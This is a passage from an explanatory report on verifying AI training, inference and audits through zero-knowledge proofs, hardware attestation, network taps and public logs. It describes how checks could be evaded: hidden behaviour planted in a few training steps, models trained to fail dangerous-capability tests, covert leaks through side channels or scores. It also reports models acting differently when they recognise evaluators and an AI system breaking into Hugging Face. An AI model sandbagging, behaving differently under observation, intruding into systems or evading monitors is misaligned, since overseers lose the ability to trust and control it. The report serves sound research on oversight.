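1. Before training, the developer publishes Merkle roots of its data and starting weights, and a hash of a secret description of the model and training procedure. It also declares limits, such as a maximum number of operations.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The developer performs one update with them and proves that it followed the description.
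3. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the roots in a chain.
4. Devices belonging to the auditor tap the cables between servers and hash the messages independently. Without them, the developer could publish a consistent record of a run that never took place.
5. The auditor picks random steps and random values within them. The developer reruns that part from stored weights, and proves that the values match the published roots, the tapped messages and the secret description.

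The auditor can choose how much to check each time. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, proving a single operation would take about 20 seconds on 1,024 graphics processors and cost $12. Proving a complete step would take about seven hours and cost $14,000. The paper suggests about 10,600 checks of varying size over a training run of 100,000 steps. Ten of these checks would cover complete steps, and all the checks together would cost $326,000.

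Fixing the order of additions so that reruns match exactly adds the larger overhead, slowing training by 1.6% to 8.2%. Hashing would bring the developer's total overhead to about 2% to 10%.

Compute limits take especially little work to check, because a developer has to cheat on a large scale to gain much. If it trains on twice as much data as it declared, half of the steps use undeclared data, and seven random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If it uses 10% more data, the auditor needs 49 checks for the same chance. Extra steps would also show up as extra messages on the tapped cables.

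The scheme is much weaker against small changes. Ten complete checks cover only one step in 10,000, and most of the other checks cover a single operation each. If a developer could plant a hidden behaviour in a few steps, the auditor would probably miss it.

The main overhead the researchers have measured so far is the slowdown from fixing the order of additions, which they tested with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors. Their figures for the overhead of proving are estimates. They think an auditor could deploy a first version in about 36 months, but list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward calculation for a complete language model in the chips' own arithmetic. They propose attempting such a proof first on a model with a million parameters, and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

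Chips also occasionally make undetected errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size, and a single error looks the same as cheating. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, or training spread over several data centres, all of which leading developers use. The paper makes a good case that sampling removes the cost barrier, but it hasn't yet shown that the whole scheme works.

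### Proving one property of the finished model

A regulator who cares more about how a model performs than how it was trained could ask for a much simpler proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the auditor first chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text in some field. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the developer has committed to the finished weights, because a developer who knew the texts in advance could train the model to do well on them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves the score without revealing the weights.

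The work needed for a proof doesn't depend on how long training took. For a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. The auditor can also compare scores for two groups of people to test for unfairness, or measure how easily the model predicts a particular document. An unusually good score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model memorised the document in training.

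A score doesn't show how much computing power or what data the developer used, so it can't be used to enforce a limit on either. A high score is also stronger evidence that a model can do something than a low score is that it can't, since a developer could train the model to fail a test on purpose. Allen and colleagues describe a broader system, ZkAudit, in which the developer also commits to its training data and proves that training on this data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the data and the weights, but the developer again has to do the extra computation needed for a proof of training.

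### Recording the traffic of a data centre

A treaty might also restrict what states do with models after training. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way for rival states to check nearly everything an AI data centre does. The method can use existing AI chips and doesn't depend on zero-knowledge proofs. Suppose State A owns the data centre and State B wants to check it.

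1. State A groups its AI servers into sealed units. Data can enter or leave a unit only through fibre-optic links that State B has tapped.
2. The taps hash all the traffic without interpreting it, and send out only the signed hashes.
3. A glass splitter gives State A a copy of what the taps send. State A recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic, to make sure the taps aren't leaking anything else. Its gateway then forwards the hashes to State B at irregular times, in case a tap has hidden a message in the timing.
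4. State A stores the traffic and lists which hashes belong to which job.
5. State B later picks hashes at random. State A has to supply the matching data to a sealed auditing room inside its own data centre. If the data is missing or has a different hash, State A fails the check.
6. The room contains at least three computers, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. Each checks the data against the hashes, reruns the job, and tests whether it complied with the treaty.
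7. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree. It normally says no more than that there was no problem, or gives the hashes of suspicious records.

Either state could block a result by making its own computer produce a different one, so a mismatch leads to an investigation. A deliberate fault can also leak one bit of information, so the states would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

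Cankaya has each state trust its own equipment and check what the other state's equipment sends out, rather than trying to build a complex chip that both can trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have worked on shared electronics for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

| Component | Why State A can accept it | Why State B can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Glass splitters and one-way links | It can inspect them, and they contain no software | The same |
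| Network taps | It recomputes every hash they send | It trusts the devices |
| Outgoing gateway | It controls the gateway | It compares what goes in with what comes out |
| Auditing computers | It trusts one of them, and nothing leaves without that computer's agreement | The same |
| Fast processors for reruns | They stay inside the sealed room | They never see the result that State A claimed, so they can't copy it |
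| Guards, cameras and sensors | It has to rely on them | It has to rely on them |

The last row is hard to avoid. If State A could run a hidden cable past the taps, State B's hashes would be incomplete. Radio signals and power lines can carry data too. Cankaya thinks engineers could limit such leaks to less than a few kilobits per second, but not to zero. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out the 810 gigabytes of weights in a model the size of Llama 3.1 would take about 200 years. But the same leak could carry about 20 words a second, enough to deliver answers from a model that the treaty bans.

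Random checks also leave room for cheating. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 processors that answers 17 billion requests a day. If State A used 100 of those processors to generate zero-knowledge proofs instead of using the auditing room, they could prove about 11,000 requests a day at the speed of zkLLM, an older system. If every proof is valid, State B can be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of requests broke the rules, which could still be nearly five million requests a day.

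The design also suits models in use better than models in training. Servers exchange far more data during training, so either the sealed unit must contain the whole training cluster or State B must sample traffic on much faster internal links. Nobody has built the full system yet, and Cankaya asks readers to find its flaws.

### Computers that nobody declared

All of these methods can work perfectly on declared computers while a state trains a forbidden model on undeclared ones. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. The same number in a hidden data centre, each performing about 400 trillion operations a second, could reach the EU's threshold in 18 days.

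Harack and colleagues explain that it is much harder to show that something doesn't exist than that it does. They rely on several kinds of evidence that have little to do with cryptography. At declared sites, inspectors would examine the hardware and then monitor it continuously, so that nobody could rewire it after they left. States would also watch one another for undeclared sites, using satellite images, information about power supplies, and spies. A site with 16,384 of these chips would draw more than 20 megawatts. Intelligence agencies can often detect such a site, but they can't reliably tell what it is computing, so inspectors would still need access.

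Chip accounting limits how much computing power a state can hide. If manufacturers have supplied it with a million AI chips and inspectors find 970,000 at declared sites, at most 30,000 of those chips are elsewhere. But 30,000 H100s could reach the EU's threshold in about ten days. A 97% complete inventory could therefore be enough for a treaty that slows a race between large developers, but useless for one that bans any training above that threshold.

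The count also misses chips made in a secret factory, though a state can't use the same money and engineers for both known and secret production. Inspectors might also have to count gaming processors that are nearly as powerful as AI chips. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites and that better algorithms will reduce the number of chips they need. Both would make cheating easier to hide.

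Armed forces may not want to reveal where their chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the computers in containers. Inspectors would check the containers and fit them with monitoring equipment, and the owner would then move them to a secret location. They also propose a neutral data centre that the states would build and guard together. A state would commit to its computations as they happened, then have the committed data tested in the neutral centre without its rivals seeing it. Cankaya prefers that the data never leave the owner's building, even encrypted. This avoids a dangerous transfer, but means every monitored data centre needs its own secure auditing room.

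### Is it worth building?

Sampling answers much of the sceptics' objection that proofs take too much computing. Even if proving a step takes 11,100 times as much computing as performing it, proving one step in 100,000 adds only 11% to the total. Researchers have much less idea what the taps, guards and inspections would cost. Cankaya gives targets rather than estimates: the equipment should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

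Secrecy is a stronger objection, because both network designs require a developer to let its rival's devices into the buildings where it keeps its most valuable secrets. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn about his personal security, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system partly because inspectors might learn companies' trade secrets. Sending out only hashes would reduce this problem for ordinary data centres. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about AI in weapons. They expect that even after five years of serious effort, states could check compliance with detailed rules for such weapons only to a limited extent.

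They do expect states to be able to check rules for data centres within that time. Separate monitoring devices might take only months of focused work, while new security features in AI chips would take years to design and spread. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that purpose-built chips would take six to ten years, so their own 36 months looks short by comparison. But training methods could change again before mid-2029, and their design already doesn't cover some of the methods used today.

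According to an essay in Lawfare that draws on the Oxford report, checking AI agreements is possible but not trivial. According to the report itself, from July 2025, without political will, AI computations will remain largely impossible to check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the tools to exist before negotiations begin, so that states have the option of an agreement. There is some precedent, since new ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. But a government that sees no prospect of a treaty has little reason to pay for the equipment.

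Harack and colleagues recommend steps a government could take without waiting for its rivals. It could start tracking AI chips and the machines that make them. It could also build AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors could later visit the data centres without seeing that equipment.

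## Trusted hardware: moving trust from the operator to the chip maker

Proofs, reruns and network taps all check a computation from outside the computer that runs it. A faster method has the computer's processor report which software it is running, in a form the computer's owner can't easily fake. Processors that can do this have a trusted execution environment, an isolated region whose memory the chip encrypts. The machine's administrator can start software inside it but can't read or change the software's data. For years only processors from companies such as Intel and AMD had this feature. According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, the H100 was the first AI chip to include it in full.

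*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that secure enclaves separate three roles. A cloud company runs the chip, the chip maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

### How attestation works

Suppose Alice wants to put a medical question to an AI model on Bob's server, without letting Bob read it.

1. At the factory, the chip maker burns a secret key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
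2. When Bob starts the server, the chip hashes the software that it loads into the isolated region. The resulting digest is called a measurement.
3. The software creates a new pair of encryption keys inside the region.
4. Alice sends a random number. The chip signs it together with the measurement and the new public key. This signed statement is an attestation.
5. Alice checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the measurement with that of the software she expects.
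6. She encrypts her question with the new public key. Bob's network carries the message, but only the software in the region can decrypt it.

If Bob changes one line of the software, the measurement changes and Alice's check fails. The random number stops him from reusing an attestation from before the change.

An AI server needs one attestation for its main processor and another for each AI chip. Alice can leave the checking to the chip makers. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and Nvidia, describe an Nvidia service that compares a chip's report with reference measurements and returns a signed result. Intel runs a similar service for its own processors and forwards the evidence about AI chips to Nvidia's service. Alice then relies on Nvidia to make the chip, certify its key and check its report.

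The measurement describes the software at the moment it loads. If an attacker later takes control through a bug, the measurement stays the same.

### Why the overhead is small

Unlike a zkSNARK prover, a chip with a trusted execution environment runs the computation normally and only signs a short statement about the software. Most of the extra work is encrypting the data that moves between chips.

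Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with and without the protection on the same server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With well-configured software, the protection slowed the models' answers by about 1–3% and training by 10–13%. FlashProve, by comparison, needs about 72 times as much GPU time to prove an answer as to produce it. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but academic researchers Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a similarly modest slowdown of 4–8% on the older H100. The slowdown shrank as the chip handled more text at once.

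Bad configuration can raise the overhead to 30–40%. Each command from the main processor to the AI chip took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test program that sent 181 commands for each step of text generation, protection lengthened a step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as a single batch, protection lengthened a step only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds. Batching helps less in training, where the chips constantly exchange results and have to encrypt all that traffic.

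These measurements cover models that fit on one server. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, but the weights of the largest models take up several terabytes. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* judged existing systems generally unsuitable for such models. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts the links among 72 AI chips, according to VentureBeat. The customer has to check these chips as one system, and Nvidia listed this among the open challenges in a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026).

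### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation since 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to handle itself. Its servers have to decrypt a request to answer it, so encrypting the connection isn't enough to keep the request from Apple. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens instead:

1. The phone removes identifying details from the information that travels outside the encrypted request. It adds a single-use credential that proves the request is legitimate without showing whose it is. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.
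2. Apple's load balancer, which doesn't know who is asking, proposes a group of servers.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation. It accepts a server only if the measurement of its software appears in a public, append-only log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it.
5. A server answers the request and deletes the data. It has no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and it discards the encryption keys for its stored data whenever it restarts.

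The first two steps limit what an attacker gains by breaking into a server. If Apple had 10,000 servers and the phone encrypted each request for 20 of them, an attacker who compromised one server could decrypt about 1 request in 500, and couldn't choose whose requests those were.

The log stops Apple from secretly connecting one customer's phone to a server that runs different software. Apple would have to log the software's measurement first, and outsiders could then ask to see the software. However, Apple gives itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so researchers may discover a flaw long after phones have begun sending data. Apple publishes all the software in the form that machines run, but only some of the security-critical source code, which makes the rest harder to review.

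Apple also makes the chips, certifies their keys and runs the servers. The security firm Trail of Bits concluded in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. If Apple itself decided to cheat, it could certify a key kept outside any chip and use it to sign whatever measurement the phone expected. The system protects much better against a hacker, a rogue administrator or an engineer who accidentally records users' requests.

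In June 2026 Apple began to spread this trust across more companies. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on servers with Nvidia's AI chips, Intel's processors and Google's Titan security chip. Nvidia says the AI chips are from its Blackwell generation, the one Asad and Grunseid tested. For any component that could leak users' data, the attestation depends on keys from at least two independent makers, so one maker's stolen key isn't enough to forge it. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google server in the system, and it still approves all the software. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

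### Other services, and audits inside a chip

Google makes a similar promise for its own service, Private AI Compute, which it says not even Google can see inside. It hired the security firm NCC Group (2025) to review parts of the design, and the firm spent 21 person-days on the architecture and 20 on the cryptography, including the attestation. For companies that build their own services, Google Cloud offers software that lets a customer's app check a server before sending it an encrypted prompt.

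The same hardware could let an auditor test a model without the developer having to trust the auditor with its weights, or the auditor having to trust the developer with the test questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which both sides check the attestation of a neutral environment and then send it their encrypted secrets. The environment runs the test and releases only the overall score. It also publishes an attestation that links the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. A customer can later use the model in another such environment and get a signed statement with each reply, showing that the reply came from the model with that score.

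The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without AI chips. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Running without an AI chip multiplied the cost by about 22, and the protection then roughly doubled it. The researchers also had to compress the model to save memory. The compressed version answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a graphics processor. An attestation can prove that one model is a compressed copy of another, but not that the two behave alike.

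Even a basic signed record would improve on what some regulators receive today. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Tina Morrison recalls that when she was a US health regulator, companies submitted test reports as PDFs, many of them containing screenshots. She now works for EQTYLab, which sells software for attested records and puts the computing overhead at 10%.

### Whom the user now trusts

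Alice no longer has to trust Bob's administrators, but she has to trust the chip maker's design. Nvidia gives outsiders little to check. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that, without public specifications, its researchers had to piece together how the protection works from scattered sources.

She also relies on the chip maker to protect its keys. Anyone with a copy of a chip's secret key can sign an attestation for software that isn't running. For one of its network devices, NVIDIA describes a certificate chain running from a root key, through an authority at its headquarters, to a separate authority for each manufacturing facility. A thief who stole one facility's signing key could certify fake devices.

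Replacing the keys inside chips takes years, because a software update can't change them. *The Half-Life of Trust* (2026) warns that a large quantum computer could recover these keys and forge attestations backdated by years. Alice's medical question may no longer matter by then, but a regulator who had archived audit results would have lost the evidence that the results were genuine.

Someone could also tamper with the server on its way from the factory. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components in its own servers, seals each server with a tamper switch and checks it again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple has also published a report of management's own claims about its controls over this process for the year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026).

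Someone competent also has to review the measured software, because attestation identifies the program but doesn't check what it does. If the software contains a line that copies every question to Bob, the attestation will still be valid.

Finally, Alice depends on whoever can physically reach the server. In 2025 researchers broke the guarantees of leading chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. AMD (2025) responded that it planned no fix, because its protection isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), also said such attacks are out of scope. In December 2025 AMD did release fixes for a different flaw that takes physical access to exploit, though it considered that one out of scope too.

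The vendors' position is reasonable if a cloud company guards its buildings and doesn't want to attack its own customers. Under that position, Alice's security depends on the company's guards as well as on the chip.

### When the other side owns the building

Under a treaty, the operator of the data centre may be the adversary. Suppose State A runs AI servers and State B wants to know which software is on them. State A owns the building and can remove chips and have a national laboratory study them for years. Chip makers don't claim to protect against this kind of attack.

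It also matters who made the chips. If a company in State A made them, that state's government could order it to sign false attestations, and State B couldn't tell. If a company in State B made them, State B has more reason to trust the keys, but State A may fear that the chips contain a hidden way to leak its secrets. The two sides are unlikely to be equally placed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. Gomes favours attestation by chips, but thinks that governing AI this way would probably require an international institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

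Ansari found that 15 of the 20 mechanisms for governing AI in use already rest on commercial technology, but none was adequate when a highly capable state ran the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* likewise says attestation alone is probably not enough in a data centre that such a state controls, and suggests adding tamper-evident enclosures and sensors that measure power use from outside. The sensors give only a rough picture of what the chips are doing, so they are less likely to expose commercial secrets. Cankaya's design avoids some of the problem by letting each state rely on its own equipment.

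Little public evidence exists on how well such combinations resist a determined attacker. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes to collect some, starting with two servers of eight H100s each. Independent attackers would try to defeat claims about where the servers are, what they are used for and which model is loaded. The company wouldn't see the test plan in advance, and the results would become public even if the attackers succeeded.

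### Speed against assumptions

The three ways of checking an AI provider's answers differ most in what they cost and whom the customer has to trust.

| | Hardware attestation | Sampled rerunning | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | About 1–3% on all answers | About as much as the original answer, for each one checked | About 72 times the original GPU time for each answer, with FlashProve |
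| Answers covered | All of them | A random sample | Those the provider proves |
| Who sees the weights | The provider and the protected software | The provider and the auditor | Only the provider |
| Arithmetic | The model's usual arithmetic | The usual arithmetic, with some tolerance for rounding | Whole numbers, in most systems |
| Main assumptions | The chip maker is honest, its keys are secret and nobody has tampered with the server | The auditor is honest and the provider can't predict the sample | Certain mathematical problems are hard and the verifier's software is correct |

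Sampling greatly reduces the computing needed for proofs. If a service gives a million answers a day and proves 300 of them, the proofs add about 2% to its computing, roughly as much as attestation does. Rerunning those 300 instead adds only 0.03%. But random checks miss rare attacks, whereas attestation can protect every answer as long as the hardware is sound.

A provider that serves the whole-number version of its model could combine the methods by attesting to every answer and proving 300 of them chosen at random. If it stole a chip's key and used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, its attestations would all pass verification, but the proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

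## What a protocol can take over from an auditor

Proofs and attestations can show which model a provider used, but an auditor has to find out whether the model and the company behind it are as safe as the company says. The auditor has to get access, choose tests, run them, interpret the results and publish the findings, and only running the tests is mainly a computation.

Auditors need access to staff as well as documents. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks even a million documents don't help auditors who can't question the staff. A cryptographic commitment can show that a document hasn't changed since last year, but the auditor still has to find out whom to ask about it.

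To choose tests, the auditor has to guess what might go wrong. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else can audit that role's work.

Running the tests is a computation if software can mark the answers. Essays and laboratory plans need an expert to mark them, which makes them harder to handle in private. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that some computations that depend on an outside source of answers, such as human judgement, have no zero-knowledge proof. It also gives a way around this. If the expert signs every grade, the developer can prove the average grade without publishing the model's replies, though everyone then relies on the expert to grade honestly.

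Interpreting the results means deciding how far they predict what the model will do elsewhere. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI companies' employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not.

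Finally, someone has to decide what to publish. Logging a report doesn't restore anything the developer removed from it beforehand.

### A private test of a private model

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about growing dangerous viruses. She keeps them secret, because a developer that had them could train its model to get them wrong. The developer keeps its weights secret. They can still run the test in a sealed environment like the one Schnabl and colleagues built:

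1. The auditor publishes a commitment to the questions and the answer key. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. They agree on a test program, including the instructions it gives the model, and both read it.
3. Each sends the environment their encrypted data. The program checks the data against the two commitments, puts the questions to the model and counts the correct answers.
4. The environment releases only the score, say 412, in a signed statement with both commitments and the program's hash.

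They could use a zero-knowledge proof instead, but the developer would then run the model itself and have to see the questions. As in zkLLMPoT, the auditor would reveal them only after the developer's commitment. FlashProve suits this test because each of its proofs checks one token and each answer is a single letter. At its batch rate, proving 1,000 answers would take about 2.6 hours on one H100.

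| | Sealed environment | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer learns | The score | The score and all the questions |
| What the auditor learns | The score | The score, and every answer unless a further proof hides them |
| Can the auditor use the questions again? | Yes | Not safely |

Either side can still cheat. The developer could commit to weights that it doesn't offer to the public, or train the model to do badly on questions about viruses. It could also test 20 versions and publish only the lowest score. The auditor should log the start of every test, which would make the 19 missing results hard to explain.

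The auditor could help the developer by putting the wrong letter in half of the answer key. A model that knew 90% of the answers would then score only about 47%. Her commitment helps expose this, because she has to publish the same questions when she retires them, and other experts can then mark them again. But if she secretly gave the developer the questions in advance, the protocol would not reveal it.

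She could also try to steal the weights through the score. A number from 0 to 1,000 can carry about 10 bits of information, so she could write a test program that outputs 10 bits of the weights instead of a count. The developer therefore has to read the program before it runs.

### ZkAudit, OATH and verifiable evaluations

The prototypes that prove audit results work on much smaller models. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which is designed for cases where a developer and its critics can't agree on a third party. The developer uses public random numbers to order the training examples and proves how it trained the model. Anyone can then submit a question as a program, and the developer proves its answer.

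The researchers tried this on image classifiers with a few million parameters and a small film recommender. Proving one update on one image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on arithmetic precision, and checking the proof took 10 milliseconds. For as little as $282, a developer could prove the fine-tuning of a classifier whose accuracy was within 1% of normal.

| Question | Estimated cost |
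|---|---|
| Does the system rank a film lower than it should? (within 5 percentage points) | $0.42 |
| The same question, within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Do any of 1,020 training images resemble a copyright holder's picture? | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | $8,456 |

The first two costs differ because the program estimates the film's rank from a random sample, which must be larger when the permitted error is smaller. For 90% confidence, a standard formula gives the sample size as ln(20)/(2*e*<sup>2</sup>), where *e* is the permitted error. An error of 5 percentage points requires a sample of 600, and an error of 1 point requires 14,979. The last audit is the most expensive because the developer has to prove the training twice.

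Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 cost with the $13 million that an S&P 500 company pays on average for a financial audit. The comparison favors ZkAudit, since the model they audited was trained on film ratings from about 6,000 users, while a financial audit covers a whole corporation. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and doesn't detect deliberately corrupted training data. For the copyright audit, a person must decide how similar two pictures may be. A developer can also refuse to answer any question.

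Two related systems prove properties of a model without covering its training. In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues used zkSNARKs to prove how accurate or fair a secret model was on public test data. They demonstrated this on several kinds of model, all far smaller than a commercial chatbot. The computation required grows with the number of test examples. OATH proves that a classifier treats groups of people equitably in the decisions it actually makes. The provider commits to its answers as it gives them, and the auditor later checks a random sample. OATH was over 1,000 times faster than the previous method for neural networks and could handle models with tens of millions of parameters.

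Chiesa and colleagues cite ZkAudit and OATH as evidence that an audit can be private and verifiable if someone can write it as an ordinary program. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks whose evidence others may want to verify again later, and sampling for services that produce a constant stream of answers.

### The METR assessment

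An audit of a leading developer in November 2026 depended much more on judgement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

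Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redactions. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR was free to say where the redactions mattered, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

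A proof could have supported some of METR's claims:

- **The benchmark trend.** Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Anthropic could commit to a table of scores and dates and cheaply prove this figure. But other reasonable methods of analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR had to choose among them.
- **Computing power.** METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Anthropic could prove from committed records that the growth had stayed below some limit, without revealing the totals.
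- **The division of computing power.** METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. A program could add up the hours, but a person would have to decide which projects count as safety.
- **The role of AI.** METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. This depends on what would have happened without AI, which no record shows.

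Zero-knowledge proofs also hide only the inputs, not the statement being proved. Anthropic redacted some estimates from its risk report, and proving one of them would have revealed it. Anthropic could instead have proved that the estimate was above or below some threshold, but such a statement can be true and still mislead. In the public version of the report, in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A proof that this factor was below 2 would have been valid, but METR thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early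 warning threshold.

METR could have used a much simpler tool: publishing a hash of the unredacted report and the data behind it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). With the hash, Congress could check that it had received the version METR wrote.

### Public logs for AI developers

Developers could also log their own records, including fingerprints of model weights, system prompts, safety policies and incident reports.

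Parts of such a system already exist. Apple's phones refuse to use servers whose software isn't in a public log. Developers who release models for download can sign them with Sigstore, which records the signatures in a public log. Anthropic publishes the system instructions for its Claude apps. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and explain any major change to it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but not in a public log.

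Witnesses could make sure that everyone sees the same log, as they do for website certificates. The other conditions for auditable trust are harder to meet, and the difficulty depends on the record.

| Record | Would a missing entry show? | Who could spot a false one? |
|---|---|---|
| Model fingerprint | Yes, if users' software rejects unlogged models | An institute that has tested the model |
| System instructions | Yes, in the same way | Any reader, if the log contains the text and not just a hash |
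| Safety policy | Yes, where a law requires one | Any reader can compare versions, but only insiders know whether staff follow them |
| Incident report | Often not | Victims and employees |

Incident reports are the weakest case for a protocol, because a developer gains by leaving them out and no software can reject an unreported incident. Victims can sometimes report incidents themselves. According to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), a system using OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face could have logged that incident. If a model misbehaves only inside the company that built it, there may be no outside victim to report it.

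Someone also has to be able to punish a developer for a false or missing entry. Browser makers can stop accepting a certificate authority's certificates. Large customers might play a similar role for AI. Taylor proposes that US federal agencies require suppliers to provide evidence from public tests, and the agencies could require log entries too.

### Who audits the auditors?

States have begun to pass laws on AI audits. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo yearly independent audits, and sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene groups to write auditing standards, while AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bans anyone else from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB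 797 orders a study of licensing. Illinois has therefore mandated audits before there is any generally accepted standard for what an auditor should do.

Companies are also inviting auditors in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's, and said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Money is only one source of influence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that seating auditors among a company's staff invites "cultural capture". One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

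The case for accredited human auditors is that much of what they need to check isn't yet defined precisely enough to prove. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do. Another argument for accreditation is that a state can withdraw a bad auditor's licence.

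Cotra also argues for checkable evidence. If auditors publish only a verdict, outsiders can't distinguish a rigorous auditor from a friendly one. Reputation corrects this problem slowly. For example, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed because it had approved Enron's accounts, but only after the fraud had come to light.

These arguments are compatible, and a licensing law could require auditors to publish signed test scores and commitments to the evidence behind their opinions. Andersen's staff shredded documents about Enron after learning that regulators were looking into the company. Commitments would have shown investigators that some documents were missing, but wouldn't have preserved them.

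## What a protocol can take over from an overseer

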